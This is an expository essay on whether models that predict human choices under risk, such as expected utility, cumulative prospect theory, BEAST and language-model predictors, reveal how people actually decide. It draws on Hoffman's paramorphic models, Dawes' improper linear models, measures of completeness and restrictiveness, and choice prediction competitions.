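# Does predicting human choices well mean a model has captured how humans decide?

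## What does it mean to predict a choice, and to explain it?

A model of choice takes a description of a decision and predicts what people will do. Psychologists and economists have tested such models mostly on gambles, because the experimenter controls every payoff and probability. In a typical problem, a person chooses between 3 units of money for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of paying 4 and a 20% chance of paying nothing. The gamble is worth 3.2 on average, slightly more than the sure amount. In *From Anomalies to Forecasts*, Erev, Ert and colleagues (2016) reported that laboratory participants given this choice took the gamble 42% of the time.

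Suppose a model forecasts 42%. Its builder could make a modest claim, that the model predicts the choice rate in this problem and others like it. A stronger claim is that the model also reproduces the patterns experimenters already know about. For example, when both chances of winning are cut to a quarter of their original values, so that people choose between 3 at 25% and 4 at 20%, the share taking the 4 rises to 61%. When people instead face the original choice repeatedly and see what each option pays, the share rises to 65%. Erev and colleagues list 14 such patterns, and a model could get the 42% right and miss all of them. The strongest claim is that people reach their answer by the same steps as the model, for instance by weighing each payoff by its probability. A model is called a process model if its builder makes this last claim.

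### What "process" means

The vision researcher David Marr gave the word a fairly exact sense in his 1982 book *Vision*, using a supermarket cash register as his example. We can ask what the register computes and why. It adds, because addition is the operation that fits our rules for combining prices, such as that buying nothing costs nothing and that the order of the goods does not matter. We can also ask how it adds, meaning how it represents the numbers and what procedure it runs on them. It might add in decimal and carry, or convert the prices to binary, add them and convert back. Finally, we can ask what physical parts carry out the procedure. A child with a pencil may follow the same procedure as the register, with quite different hardware.

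Claims about process belong to Marr's middle level, representation and procedure. A cash register gives the same total whichever procedure it runs, so a customer who checks receipts learns what it computes but very little about how. Marr thought behaviour could still provide evidence about the procedure, because different procedures tend to fail in different ways when they are pushed to their limits or deprived of information. Evidence of this kind led him and his colleague Tomaso Poggio to abandon their first account of how the brain matches the images from two eyes, though they kept their theory of what the brain was computing.

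Explanation is somewhat broader than process. In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) holds that an account explains a decision when evidence ties it to whatever produced or shaped the choice. That could be a sequence of steps, a preference such as a strong dislike of losses, or a piece of information the person attended to. Wang also distinguishes explaining a choice from writing plausible reasons for it, which language models do well. A fluent story about why someone took the sure 3 can be convincing even if it is false.

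### Two theories of one gamble

The oldest formal account is expected utility theory. A person assigns each amount of money x a utility u(x), weights it by its probability p, and adds up:

EU = sum of p × u(x)

A common utility function is u(x) = x^a, where a below 1 means that each extra unit of money adds less utility than the one before. With a = 0.5, the sure 3 has a utility of 1.73 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.8 × 2 = 1.60, so the person takes the sure amount. With a = 0.88, the sure amount has a utility of 2.63 and the gamble 2.71, so the person gambles. The choice switches at about a = 0.78.

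The theory rules out a change of preference between the two pairs. The second pair divides every chance of winning in the first by four, which divides both expected utilities by four and does not change their order. Anyone who follows the theory exactly and chooses the sure 3 must therefore also choose the 25% chance of 3.

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, altered both ingredients. In their cumulative prospect theory (CPT), people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, with the value function

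v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses

and they replace probabilities by decision weights, using the function

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The theory is "cumulative" because the weight on a gain is w(the chance of getting at least that much) minus w(the chance of getting more). Weights on losses are calculated the same way, working up from the worst outcome, with a separate γ. The worth of the gamble is the sum of each outcome's value times its weight. Tversky and Kahneman estimated the parameters separately for each of 25 graduate students, and the medians were α = β = 0.88, λ = 2.25, and γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

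With these numbers, an 80% chance gets a weight of only 0.61. The gamble is then worth 0.61 × 3.39, or about 2.06, well below the sure amount's 2.63. In the second pair, a 25% chance gets a weight of 0.29 and a 20% chance gets 0.26. These weights are close enough that the gamble with the larger prize is worth more.

| | 3 for sure, or 4 at 80% | 3 at 25%, or 4 at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Observed share taking the 4 | 42% | 61% |
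| Expected utility with a = 0.5 (worth of the 3; of the 4) | 1.73; 1.60 | 0.43; 0.40 |
| CPT with median parameters (worth of the 3; of the 4) | 2.63; 2.06 | 0.76; 0.88 |

So CPT reproduces the reversal, but that doesn't show that people multiply weights by values. Someone could pick the sure 3 and then the 4 at 20% without multiplying anything, by taking the option with the better worst outcome and, when the worst outcomes tie and the chances are close, the one with the bigger prize. Erev and colleagues cite Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, who found a simple rule of thumb that covers the anomalies behind the original prospect theory. Erev and colleagues also describe a different process, in which people recall or imagine a few outcomes and choose whichever option did better in them. Their own model, BEAST, combines such sampling with expected values.

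### From one person to a percentage

Nothing in the table is a percentage except the observed rates. Taken literally, CPT with one set of parameters has everybody choosing the sure 3. To get a rate out of it, a modeller has to add a rule for how people err, and a usual one is

P(taking the 4) = 1 / (1 + e^(−sD))

where D is the worth of the 4 option minus the worth of the 3 option, and s sets how sharply people respond to the difference. With s = 1 the forecasts become 36% and 53%. The choice of rule is no detail. Stott (2006), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory's Functional Menagerie*, counted 256 versions of CPT that researchers could assemble from published value functions, weighting functions and error rules, and found that the parts interact.

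People's valuations of the same gamble are noisy. When Tversky and Kahneman asked their students to price the same six gambles again in a later session, the two sets of answers correlated at only 0.55 on average. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) offers one way to picture this, in which each person has a fixed sum that is worth exactly as much to them as the gamble, and a random disturbance shifts that sum each time they choose. Someone whose fixed sum is 2.9 will usually take a sure 3 over the gamble, but will sometimes choose the gamble.

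This makes a rate of 42% ambiguous, because 42 people in 100 might always gamble, or everyone might gamble 42% of the time. The reversal that seemed to rule out expected utility is ambiguous too. Imagine 100 people who all follow expected utility with some noise. Of these, 36 like the gamble so much that they take the 4 in both pairs. The other 64 prefer the 3 but choose the 4 by mistake about 9% of the time in the first pair. Dividing the chances by four also divides the gap in worth by four, so under the error rule above, the same 64 people make this mistake about 36% of the time in the second pair. The group's rates of choosing the 4 are then 42% and 59%, close to the observed 42% and 61%.

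Predicting a population and predicting a person are therefore separate tasks, and researchers score them separately. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition with two tracks. In one, entrants predicted the average choice rate in new problems. In the other, they predicted what particular individuals would do in problems where the entrants could already see other people's choices.

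### How to score a forecast

The invented crowd matches the observed rates better than CPT does, but this doesn't show that it predicts well, because its numbers were chosen after the rates were known. Predictive accuracy here means how close a model comes to choices that weren't used to fit it. Researchers get such held-out data by setting some choices aside, or by collecting more after the modellers have committed to a model. What they hold out matters, because new answers to old gambles are easier to predict than answers to new gambles.

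Forecasts of choice rates are usually scored by mean squared error. The CPT forecasts of 36% and 53% miss by 6 and 8 percentage points, so their score is the average of 0.06² and 0.08², or 0.005. Without an error rule, CPT would forecast 0% and 100% and score 0.164. Plonsky and colleagues found a similar gap on 48 held-out problems, where CPT scored 0.0198 with an error rule and 0.1406 without one. The value and weighting functions have the same form in both versions, so most of that gap comes from how the model handles noise.

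The usual score for predicting a single choice is negative log-likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what the person did. Lower is better. Giving each of two options a 50% chance always scores 0.693. A model that put 80% on the option the person took scores 0.223, and one that put 80% on the other option scores 1.609. A model that gave the actual choice zero probability has an infinite score, and *S1CogBench* (2026) notes that this is a real risk with models that round their probabilities. In one of the benchmark's tasks, uniform guessing scores 1.386, the value for four equally likely options. Nox gave the most correct answers of any open model on that task, but it scored 1.552 at predicting people's answers, which is worse than uniform guessing.

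A model's score is hard to interpret without knowing the best score possible. Take the average log-likelihood score, where lower is better. If 42% of people take the gamble and a model has no information about who is choosing, its best prediction is 42%, which scores 0.680, barely better than guessing 50%. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) calls this limit the noise ceiling, defined as the best performance anyone could achieve given the randomness in people's responses. The ceiling depends on what information the model has. In *Centaur* (2024), a language model trained on psychology experiments beat the estimated ceiling on two datasets because it could use other responses from the same session. When the researchers made it predict each response independently, it reached only about half of the ceiling.

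Researchers also have to estimate the ceiling from finite data. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021), which addresses the same problem for models of brain activity, uses a very flexible model to set upper and lower bounds on the ceiling. The upper bound is the model's score on the data used to fit it, which is too high, and the lower bound is its score on held-out data, which is slightly too low.

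Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, turned the idea into a single number:

completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − best achievable error)

They used 8,906 answers from 179 students, who had each stated the smallest sure payment they would accept in place of each of 50 gambles. The baseline, which predicts the gamble's average payoff, had a mean squared error of 103.81. Expected utility reduced the error to 99.67, and CPT reduced it to 67.38. To find the best achievable error, they built a lookup table that predicts the average answer other students gave to the same gamble. Its error was 65.58. CPT is therefore (103.81 − 67.38) / (103.81 − 65.58), or 95% complete, and expected utility is 11% complete. CPT's error is nearly as low as anyone could achieve using only the payoffs and probabilities, although 67.38 looks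 poor on its own.

Fudenberg and colleagues point out that the figure is specific to that dataset, in which every gamble had just two outcomes. The lookup table gives no prediction for a fifty-first gamble. Fudenberg and colleagues also left open whether CPT did so well because it matches behaviour or because it is flexible enough to fit almost any data. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) later took up that question in *How Flexible is that Functional Form* by measuring restrictiveness, or how badly a model fits made-up data.

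### Who needs to know

The difference between predicting and explaining matters to psychologists because they want to know how people decide. *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (2026) describes discovering the computational principles behind behaviour as a chief aim of cognitive science, but the models that now predict best across many tasks are mostly black boxes. Oh and Gobet train such models but do not regard them as theories of cognition. They use them to estimate the noise ceiling, and so how much a theory could still improve. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) is more critical and faults the work on Centaur for leaving out eye-tracking data and verbal protocols (records of people thinking aloud), which cognitive scientists have collected for half a century.

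A good forecast may be enough for engineers. Plonsky and colleagues suggest that predictions of human decisions would help with autonomous vehicles and kidney exchange programmes, and *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) uses the same kind of model to study how programmers read code. In each case the engineer relies on a learned human model, which is fitted to human behaviour and used in place of people.

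Working out what people want from what they choose is harder, because a system has to assume something about how choices go wrong. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes several possibilities, including that people choose at random under time pressure or cannot tell two similar options apart. A woman who keeps choosing a sure 3 over an 80% chance of 4 may get little extra satisfaction from a fourth unit of money, in which case an assistant acting for her should also take the sure amount. Or she may be treating the 80% chance as if it were 61%, and might want the gamble if someone showed her how often it pays. A forecast of her next choice could be the same in both cases.

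## Why can a model with the wrong process predict well?

Suppose a woman choosing between two flats cares whether each one is near her work, has a garden and is quiet. She might give a flat 4 points for being near work, 2 for a garden and 1 for quiet, and take the flat with the higher total. Or she might compare the flats on each feature in that order, take the one that is better on the first feature that differs, and ignore the rest. Psychologists call these pieces of information cues. They call the second rule lexicographic because dictionaries also order words by the first letter that differs.

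Three yes/no cues give eight possible flats, which make 28 pairs, and the two rules give the same choice in every pair. The 4 points for the first cue outweigh the 3 that the other two can supply together, and the 2 points for the second outweigh the 1 for the third, so the flat that is better on the first cue where the two differ always has the higher total. A researcher could watch the woman choose between such flats a thousand times without learning which rule she uses. Philosophers call this underdetermination, which means that the evidence fits more than one account.

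Now suppose she grades each cue from 0 to 2, and one flat scores (1,0,0) and another (0,2,2). The lexicographic rule predicts she will choose the first flat because it is nearer to work. The adding rule predicts the second because its weighted total is 6, compared with 4 for the first. Both rules were equally accurate on the yes/no flats, so that accuracy doesn't show which one will predict this choice correctly.

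Pairs like this are rare. Graded cues allow 27 different flats, which form 351 pairs, and the rules disagree on only six of them. In another 16 pairs the totals tie, so adding gives no answer. If the woman decides lexicographically, a model that adds up points and chooses at random when the totals tie will predict about 96% of her choices over all the pairs, even though it is wrong on all six where the rules disagree.

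Those six pairs would rule out adding with weights of 4, 2 and 1, but not adding in general, because with weights of 9, 3 and 1 the totals match the lexicographic rule on all 351 pairs. If she really adds with weights of 4, 2 and 1, however, no ordering of the cues will make a lexicographic rule match all her choices. Because adding has adjustable weights that let it imitate the lexicographic rule, its success is weaker evidence of how she decides than the lexicographic rule's success would be.

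The problem can remain even when a researcher has seen every choice a person could make. Suppose someone picks x over y, y over z and z over x, and picks x when all three are available. Nobody with a single fixed ranking who always considered every option would choose like this. Akgün and Gerasimou (2026), in *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*, give three explanations:

- The person drops z whenever y is available, then picks from what is left using the ranking z, x, y.
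- The person ranks them x, y, z, but overlooks x when the only alternative is z.
- The person ranks them y, z, x, but notices only x whenever x and y are both available.

Each explanation comes from a different published model, and a computer search found 12, 11 and 6 versions of the three models that fit these four choices perfectly. Three options allow no other menus, so the person has no further choices to make among them. Yet the person's top-ranked option differs across the three explanations.

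### Clinicians and equations

Psychologists ran into this problem when they began writing equations for the judgments of clinicians, who look at a set of test scores and rate a patient. The simplest equation is a weighted sum,

J = A₁X₁ + A₂X₂ + … + AₖXₖ

where J is the clinician's rating, each X is a score and each A is a weight that the researcher estimates from past ratings. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, tried this on two judges who had rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information. The best weighted sums correlated with their ratings at 0.95 and 0.83. Both judges came back several days later and rated the same people again. The first judge's ratings had a reliability of 0.88, so the equation followed that judge more closely than the judge's own second attempt did.

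Hoffman did not conclude that the judge was computing a weighted sum. He argued that even perfect prediction would not show that anyone had "discovered" the mental process, and he gave a small proof. Suppose the equation J = X + Y predicts a judge's ratings well. Then so does

J = √(X² + Y² + 2XY)

because the expression under the root is (X + Y)², and the two equations agree whenever the total isn't negative. Someone who followed the second equation step by step would square, multiply, add and take a root. The ratings give no reason to prefer either procedure.

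Hoffman took his name for such equations from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate, so analyzing their composition alone gives the same formula, but optical tests reveal that their crystals have different structures. Mineralogists call calcite a paramorph of aragonite, and Hoffman called an equation that reproduces someone's judgments a paramorphic representation. The equation describes the judgments correctly at one level, but it doesn't establish what a different kind of test would show.

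Hoffman also studied a counselling psychologist, "D", whose account of his own judgments seemed to conflict with the equation. D had rated people's sociability from eight personality scores and explained at length how he did it. He said that some scores mattered only in pairs, and only when both were extreme. Hoffman built those features into a more complicated equation, which correlated with D's ratings at 0.88. A plain weighted sum did slightly better, at 0.91. Hoffman wondered whether people like to think they are more complex than they are, though he admitted that it was reckless to conclude this from one person.

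Birnbaum (1973) used two invented datasets to show that a wrong model can correlate with the data more highly than the right one. He objected to choosing between models by their correlations, and recommended testing for particular deviations from a model's predictions instead. D's complicated equation was also only one guess at what D meant. A weighted sum can fit best because nobody has yet written down a good alternative, and this seems to have happened with a well-known set of patient diagnoses collected by the psychologist Paul Meehl. Researchers had looked for nonlinear judgment in those data without success. A later reanalysis, *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment*, used models in which the spread of a patient's scores matters as well as their level, and these fitted better than the weighted sum.

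### Why adding works so well

Weighted sums predict well for reasons that have little to do with how people think. Dawes (1972) gave three in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*. The main one is that in most of these tasks, each cue is related to the outcome in the same direction, whatever the values of the other cues. For example, a graduate applicant with a higher test score is a better prospect at any level of past grades. When this is true, a weighted sum closely approximates almost any way of combining the cues, as Dawes and a colleague found by simulating various nonlinear rules.

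His other two reasons concern measurement error. Random error in the ratings weakens every correlation between a cue and the ratings by the same factor, so on average it doesn't change the relative weights. Error in the cues makes the best prediction rule more like a weighted sum. Suppose the true rule is that a patient qualifies only if two scores both exceed a cutoff. On a graph of one score against the other, the qualifying patients fill a rectangle with a sharp corner. If the scores are noisy, the best boundary for predicting who qualifies becomes a curve, and with enough noise it is nearly a straight line, which is the boundary a weighted sum gives.

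In one experiment, the experimenters knew the true process because they had made it up. They showed people ellipses that varied in size, eccentricity and greyness, and gave each ellipse a value by the formula ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k are its scores on the three dimensions. Because the formula multiplies the scores in pairs, an ellipse scoring (3,3,3) is worth 27 and one scoring (1,1,7) is worth only 15, although both sets of scores add up to 9. Yet adding the three scores gave predictions that correlated with the true values at 0.97.

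Researchers had also found that an equation fitted to a judge's predictions often forecasts the real outcome better than the judge does. In 1971 Dawes explained this by saying that the equation picks up the judge's sound principles and leaves out the effects of tiredness, boredom and headaches. If he was right, the equation's success is evidence about how the judge thinks. He then tested this explanation by having an assistant build 10,000 equations for each task with random weights, fixing only whether each cue raised or lowered the prediction. The table gives the correlations with the real outcomes, which Dawes published with Bernard Corrigan in 1974 and summarised in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979).

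| What was to be predicted | Judges | Equations fitted to the judges | Random weights (average) | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| First-year grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| First-year grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Value of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

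Random weights did about as well as the weights taken from the judges, and equal weights did better in every task. Dawes wrote of his earlier explanation, "I was wrong." The equations had beaten the judges, but almost any equation whose weights had the right signs would have done so too.

These figures are for predicting grades and diagnoses, but the same mathematics applies to predicting the judges. Dawes points out that X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80 when X and Y are unrelated. If X and Y correlate at 0.5, as test scores often do, the correlation between the two sums rises to 0.93. So an equation that gives X twice the weight of Y will predict fairly well the judgments of someone who gives Y twice the weight of X. Near the best weights, accuracy barely changes as the weights change, which decision theorists call a flat maximum. Forecasts can therefore be accurate even when the weights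 are somewhat wrong, which makes it hard to infer from the weights what a judge cared about.

### Acting "as if"

In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), the economist Milton Friedman defended theories whose assumptions are plainly false as descriptions of people. His best-known example is an expert billiard player, whose shots we can predict by supposing that he estimates the angles exactly and solves the equations of motion. Nobody believes he does this, but he wouldn't be an expert unless he could reach about the same result some other way. Similarly, Friedman thought firms behave as if they calculate their most profitable output, because firms that stray far from it tend to go out of business. He concluded that economists should judge a theory by how well it predicts what they want to explain, not by whether its assumptions are realistic.

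Hoffman held much the same view of his equations. He thought a model that predicts judgments well and leads to further testable predictions is good enough for science, whether or not it resembles anything in the judge's mind.

Herbert Simon, who studied how managers make decisions, replied to Friedman in 1963. Friedman wanted to use market prices to support the assumption that business people find the most profitable course. Simon answered that we can observe what business people do, so it makes no sense to rely on indirect evidence. The philosopher Daniel Hausman added an argument about the future in *Why Look Under the Hood?* (1992). A test drive shows how a used car runs today, but a buyer who wants to know how it will run next year, or in the mountains, has good reason to open the hood.

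Friedman's own example seems to me to support Hausman, because the billiard player matches the equations only where practice has taught him to. If someone tilts the table, a physicist can add a term for the slope and still work out the right shot, but the player will probably miss until he adjusts. "As if" models are reasonable when something such as practice or competition keeps behaviour close to the model, and when the forecaster predicts only under the conditions where this has happened. Neither is guaranteed when people choose between unfamiliar gambles.

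### Models that could have fitted anything

A wrong model can predict well because several processes can lead to the same choices, or because the model is flexible enough to fit whatever people do. Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler raised the problem of flexibility in psychology in *How Persuasive Is a Good Fit?* (2000). They argued that readers learn almost nothing from a good fit unless they also know which results the theory could not have fitted, whether the data are precise enough to exclude those results, and whether any of them was likely to occur. A theory that fits a rising curve deserves little credit if it could also have fitted a falling one, or if nobody seriously expected anything but a rise.

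Testing a model on held-out data catches one that has memorised chance patterns in one sample, but it doesn't always catch one with the wrong process. With plenty of data, a very flexible model can learn whatever regular pattern people show and predict new answers accurately. The extreme example is the lookup table that Fudenberg and colleagues used to estimate the best achievable error on their gambles. It is 100% complete by construction, and it would have been just as complete if people had valued the gambles in an entirely different way.

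Fudenberg and colleagues measure this flexibility directly, by fitting a model to data that nobody produced. In their application the data are people's average valuations of each gamble, in sure money. They start by ruling out absurd patterns. A valuation has to lie between the gamble's two prizes, and a gamble that is better in every respect can't have a lower valuation. They then draw 100 patterns at random from those that remain, each with a made-up valuation for every gamble. For each pattern they adjust the model's parameters to fit as closely as possible and calculate

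discrepancy = model's error on the pattern / simple baseline's error on the pattern

The baseline is again each gamble's average payoff. A discrepancy of 0 means the model fits the made-up pattern perfectly, and 1 means it does no better than the baseline. Restrictiveness is the average discrepancy over all the patterns, so a model that can fit anything has a restrictiveness of 0.

They applied this to CPT on 25 gambles with only gains. In their version, the parameter α bends the value of money, and γ and η shape how people weight probabilities. This version's restrictiveness was 0.29, meaning that it achieved 71% of the possible improvement over the baseline on computer-generated valuations, compared with 95% on the valuations people gave. So CPT would probably have achieved most of its improvement on the real data even if people had valued the gambles differently.

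Removing parameters shows where the rest comes from. The last column of the table below is restrictiveness minus the discrepancy on the real data, one of the ways Fudenberg and colleagues suggest combining the two measures. It is positive when a model fits people's choices better than it fits made-up patterns.

| Adjustable parameters | Completeness on real data | Restrictiveness | Advantage on real data |
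|---|---|---|---|
| Value of money and both weighting parameters (α, γ, η) | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Value of money and one weighting parameter (α, γ) | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Both weighting parameters (γ, η) | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Value of money only (α), which is expected utility | 0.18 | 0.81 | −0.01 |

The version with only the two weighting parameters loses 4 points of completeness but is far more restrictive. This is some evidence that unequal weighting of probabilities is a real regularity in these answers, whatever process produces it. Expected utility is highly restrictive, but it fits people no better than it fits random patterns. The two versions in the middle rows each have two parameters but differ in how restrictive they are, so counting parameters is a poor way to measure flexibility.

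Restrictiveness depends on the gambles and on how the analyst generates the made-up data. When Fudenberg and colleagues slightly varied the random distribution used to generate the data, CPT's restrictiveness ranged from 0.17 to 0.41, with an average of 0.30. On a set of three-outcome gambles, it was 0.50. CPT is therefore easier to prove wrong on gambles with more outcomes, and reaching 95% completeness on two-outcome gambles was not a very demanding test.

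Akgün and Gerasimou found the same trade-off with models that have no numerical parameters. They studied 277 members of a knitting website who chose among dress patterns, 195 of whom chose consistently with a fixed ranking. Among the other 82, one model of limited attention fitted 91.5% perfectly, while a model in which people first make a shortlist fitted only 4.8%. But the attention models also fitted far more of the choices that a computer made at random. An attention model ranks first if we subtract each model's success rate on random choices from its rate on real ones, but the shortlisting model ranks first if we divide the real rate by the random one.

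### Counting the rules

Another way to test a simple theory is to ask how few rules would account for a person's choices. *How Many Mechanisms* (Seror, 2026) starts with eight rules that have no parameters. Under one, a person chooses the gamble with the better worst outcome, and under another, the gamble with the better most likely outcome. The salience rule bases the choice on the comparison of payoffs with the largest contrast, and the regret rule avoids the largest missed gain. Two more rules are to always choose the left option and to always choose the right option.

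For each choice, Seror lists the rules that would have produced it, then assigns the choice to one of those rules so that as few rules as possible account for most of the choices. The index is the sum of the squares of each rule's share of the choices. If one rule covers 70% of a person's choices and another covers 30%, the index is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. It would be 1 if a single rule covered every choice.

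The largest dataset had 686 people from a 2018 prediction competition, and their average index was 0.545. The left and right rules together cover all possible choices, which guarantees an average of about 0.52, so only the remaining 0.028 needs explaining. In data from an earlier competition, in 2015, the remainder was 0.006.

A small excess could still be informative if the usual theories can't produce it. To test this, Seror fitted CPT to each person, simulated choices from the fitted model and calculated the index for those choices. For 61.5% of people, the real index was significantly higher than the simulated values. With BEAST, Erev and colleagues' model, the figure was 52.9%. Both tests kept the set of gambles fixed. When Seror also resampled the gambles, the figure for CPT dropped to 23%, which means that much of the result depends on which gambles people happened to face.

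Salience alone accounted for about 40% of the excess, and salience, regret and the two rules about the best and the most likely outcome together accounted for 90%. Seror warns against concluding that people use about four rules, because the index measures how compactly a particular list of rules can organise the choices, not how many mechanisms produced them. It also ignores the order of repeated choices, so a person who switches at random and a person who learns can get the same score. For a third dataset, Seror fitted a model in which each person judges outcomes against their own reference point, and only 1.4% of people had an index significantly higher than that model produced. Comparing outcomes with a reference point can therefore produce choices that the rules summarise about as compactly.

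### When success does rule out rivals

Wrong models don't always predict well. Fudenberg and colleagues tested models of how people make up sequences of coin tosses, and the best was only 24% complete. Accurate prediction is therefore a test that some models fail, which raises the question of how much passing it should count in a model's favor.

Suppose the woman choosing between flats follows one of the two rules but picks the flat her rule rejects 10% of the time. On a pair where the rules disagree, she is nine times as likely to make the lexicographic choice if she follows the lexicographic rule as if she adds with weights of 4, 2 and 1. If she makes the lexicographic choice on all six such pairs, the evidence favours the lexicographic rule by 9⁶, or about 531,000, to 1. On pairs where the rules agree, each choice is as likely under one rule as under the other, so the odds stay at 1 to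 1 however many choices the researcher collects.

This is why the variety of problems matters more than the number. A wide range is more likely to include problems on which rival models predict different choices, which is especially useful when the researcher doesn't know in advance what the rivals will be. Variety alone is inefficient, though, since fewer than 2% of the graded pairs separated the two rules. Researchers who already have two theories in mind do better to look for problems on which they disagree.

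A correct prediction is also stronger evidence for a model when it could more easily have been wrong. Meehl (1990) describes psychological theories that are too weak to predict a number and imply only that one group will score higher than another. If neither direction is more likely beforehand, such a theory has an even chance of being right by luck. Predicting a choice rate of 42% in a new problem and coming within two or three points is much harder. If a model does this on hundreds of problems without any adjustment, luck and flexibility are poor explanations for its success, and the results count strongly against rival models that predict clearly different rates.

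But this evidence counts against them only in their original form. Expected utility, for instance, is consistent with the reversal in the previous section once it allows for random mistakes. Similarly, the six pairs of flats rule out one set of weights, but not the weights 9, 3 and 1. To rule out adding altogether, a researcher would need an independent reason to reject weights that fall this steeply, or evidence other than choices, such as a record of which cues the woman looked at.

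Fudenberg and colleagues found an example of this outside gambling when they compared models of how people play simple two-person games for the first time, using 466 different games. In the cognitive hierarchy model, some players choose at random, others choose the best reply to random play, and others reason further about opponents who are themselves reasoning. The model is very restrictive, and it fitted real play far better than made-up play, which counts in its favor. But a simpler model predicted better and was even more restrictive. In the simpler model, everyone tries to choose the best reply to random play but sometimes makes mistakes. When Fudenberg and colleagues added mistakes to the cognitive hierarchy model too, it predicted slightly better than the simpler model, though it was much more flexible. These results are good evidence against a hierarchy of players who never make mistakes,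 but they don't settle whether people think more than one step ahead.

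## What have the choice prediction competitions shown?

Accuracy is stronger evidence for a model when the model is tested on many varied problems and its builder cannot adjust it after seeing the results. Choice prediction competitions meet both conditions. The organisers run an experiment, publish the choices people made and invite other researchers to build models from them. They then score every entry by the same measure on new problems whose results the entrants have not seen.

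Erev, Ert and Roth organised an early choice prediction competition in 2010 on market entry games, in which players decide whether to enter a market that pays less as more of them enter. *Psychological Forest*, by Plonsky, Erev and colleagues, reports that models built on social science had a large advantage over purely data-driven ones in the competitions of that time.

The 2015 competition, CPC15, was about gambles. Erev and colleagues ran it because research on choice had found opposite tendencies. People tend to give a rare outcome too much weight when they read its probability, and too little when they have learned about it from experience. With a separate theory for each finding, a forecaster can't predict which tendency will be stronger in a new problem.

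CPC15 used 150 problems and 446 participants. Entrants received the results for 90 training problems, 30 of which the organisers had picked for their interest to researchers. A computer drew the other 60 training problems and the 60 test problems at random from the same range. Each participant faced 30 problems and chose 25 times in each, seeing what both options had paid after every choice except the first five. Some descriptions left out the probabilities, a condition researchers call ambiguity. For each test problem, entrants had to forecast the average choice rate in each block of five choices, or 300 rates in all.

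Forecasting 50% every time gave a mean squared error of 0.0762. BEAST, which the organisers had built as a baseline, scored 0.0099. The winning entry added a rule of thumb to BEAST and scored 0.0088, though the improvement was not statistically significant. Three entries used versions of CPT, and the best one's error was 187% of BEAST's (Agassi and Plonsky, 2024, *Beyond analytic bounds*).

### How BEAST reaches a choice

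BEAST simulates a crowd of people and predicts the share of them who choose each option. According to *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, the crowd has 4,000 members. Each simulated person takes option A over option B if

(EV_A − EV_B) + (ST_A − ST_B) + e > 0

The first bracket is the difference between the options' expected values, which are the average payoffs implied by their descriptions. When a description leaves out the probabilities, the model estimates the expected value. The second bracket is the difference between the averages of a few outcomes that the person imagines for each option. The last term is random noise, which the model sets to zero when one option is at least as good as the other in every respect.

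To imagine an outcome, the simulated person uses one of four "sampling tools":

- The unbiased tool draws an outcome with the probabilities in the description.
- The uniform tool ignores the probabilities and treats every listed outcome as equally likely.
- The sign tool uses the probabilities but registers only whether the outcome is a gain or a loss, and not how large it is.
- The contingent pessimism tool picks the worst outcome. Whether it applies depends on things such as how far apart the worst outcomes of the two options are.

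In each draw, the person applies the same tool and the same level of luck to both options. People in the crowd differ in how noisy they are, how many outcomes they imagine and how often they use the biased tools. A person with bias parameter β uses the unbiased tool with probability 1/(1 + β), and the three biased tools split the remaining probability equally.

In the earlier choice between a sure 3 and an 80% chance of 4, the gamble's expected value is higher by 0.2. Someone who imagines three outcomes with the unbiased tool has a 51% chance (0.8³) of seeing the gamble pay all three times, and will then take it unless noise changes the choice. If the gamble fails even once, its imagined average is at most 2.67, which is at least 0.33 below the sure amount and outweighs the 0.2 advantage. One draw with the pessimism tool has the same effect. So the model can predict that many people will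 refuse the gamble despite its higher expected value, without assuming that anyone has a curved utility function.

In the second pair, with 3 at 25% and 4 at 20%, pessimism no longer favours the smaller prize, because the worst outcome of both options is 0. With the uniform tool, either both options pay or neither does, and the 4 is better whenever they pay. With the unbiased tool, the 4 comes out ahead in 20% of draws and the 3 in only 5%. The 4 therefore becomes more popular, as it does among real people. Feedback also favours the 4 in the first pair, because people see the gamble beat the sure amount four times in five.

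CPT accounts for the same reversal by assuming that people distort the probabilities. It also assumes that they value each option separately, so the worth of a gamble doesn't depend on the alternative. In BEAST, people compare the two options draw by draw, which makes them sensitive to regret, meaning how much worse they would do than with the other option.

### Twenty entries and a near-tie

The 2018 competition, CPC18, kept the CPC15 problems and added 120 more, in which either option could have up to ten outcomes. The data included 694,500 choices by 926 people. Entrants submitted working code by 24 July 2018, and the organisers published the 60 test problems the next day. Forty-six teams registered, and the organisers received 20 models in time. In a later survey, entrants reported spending an average of 66 hours on their models.

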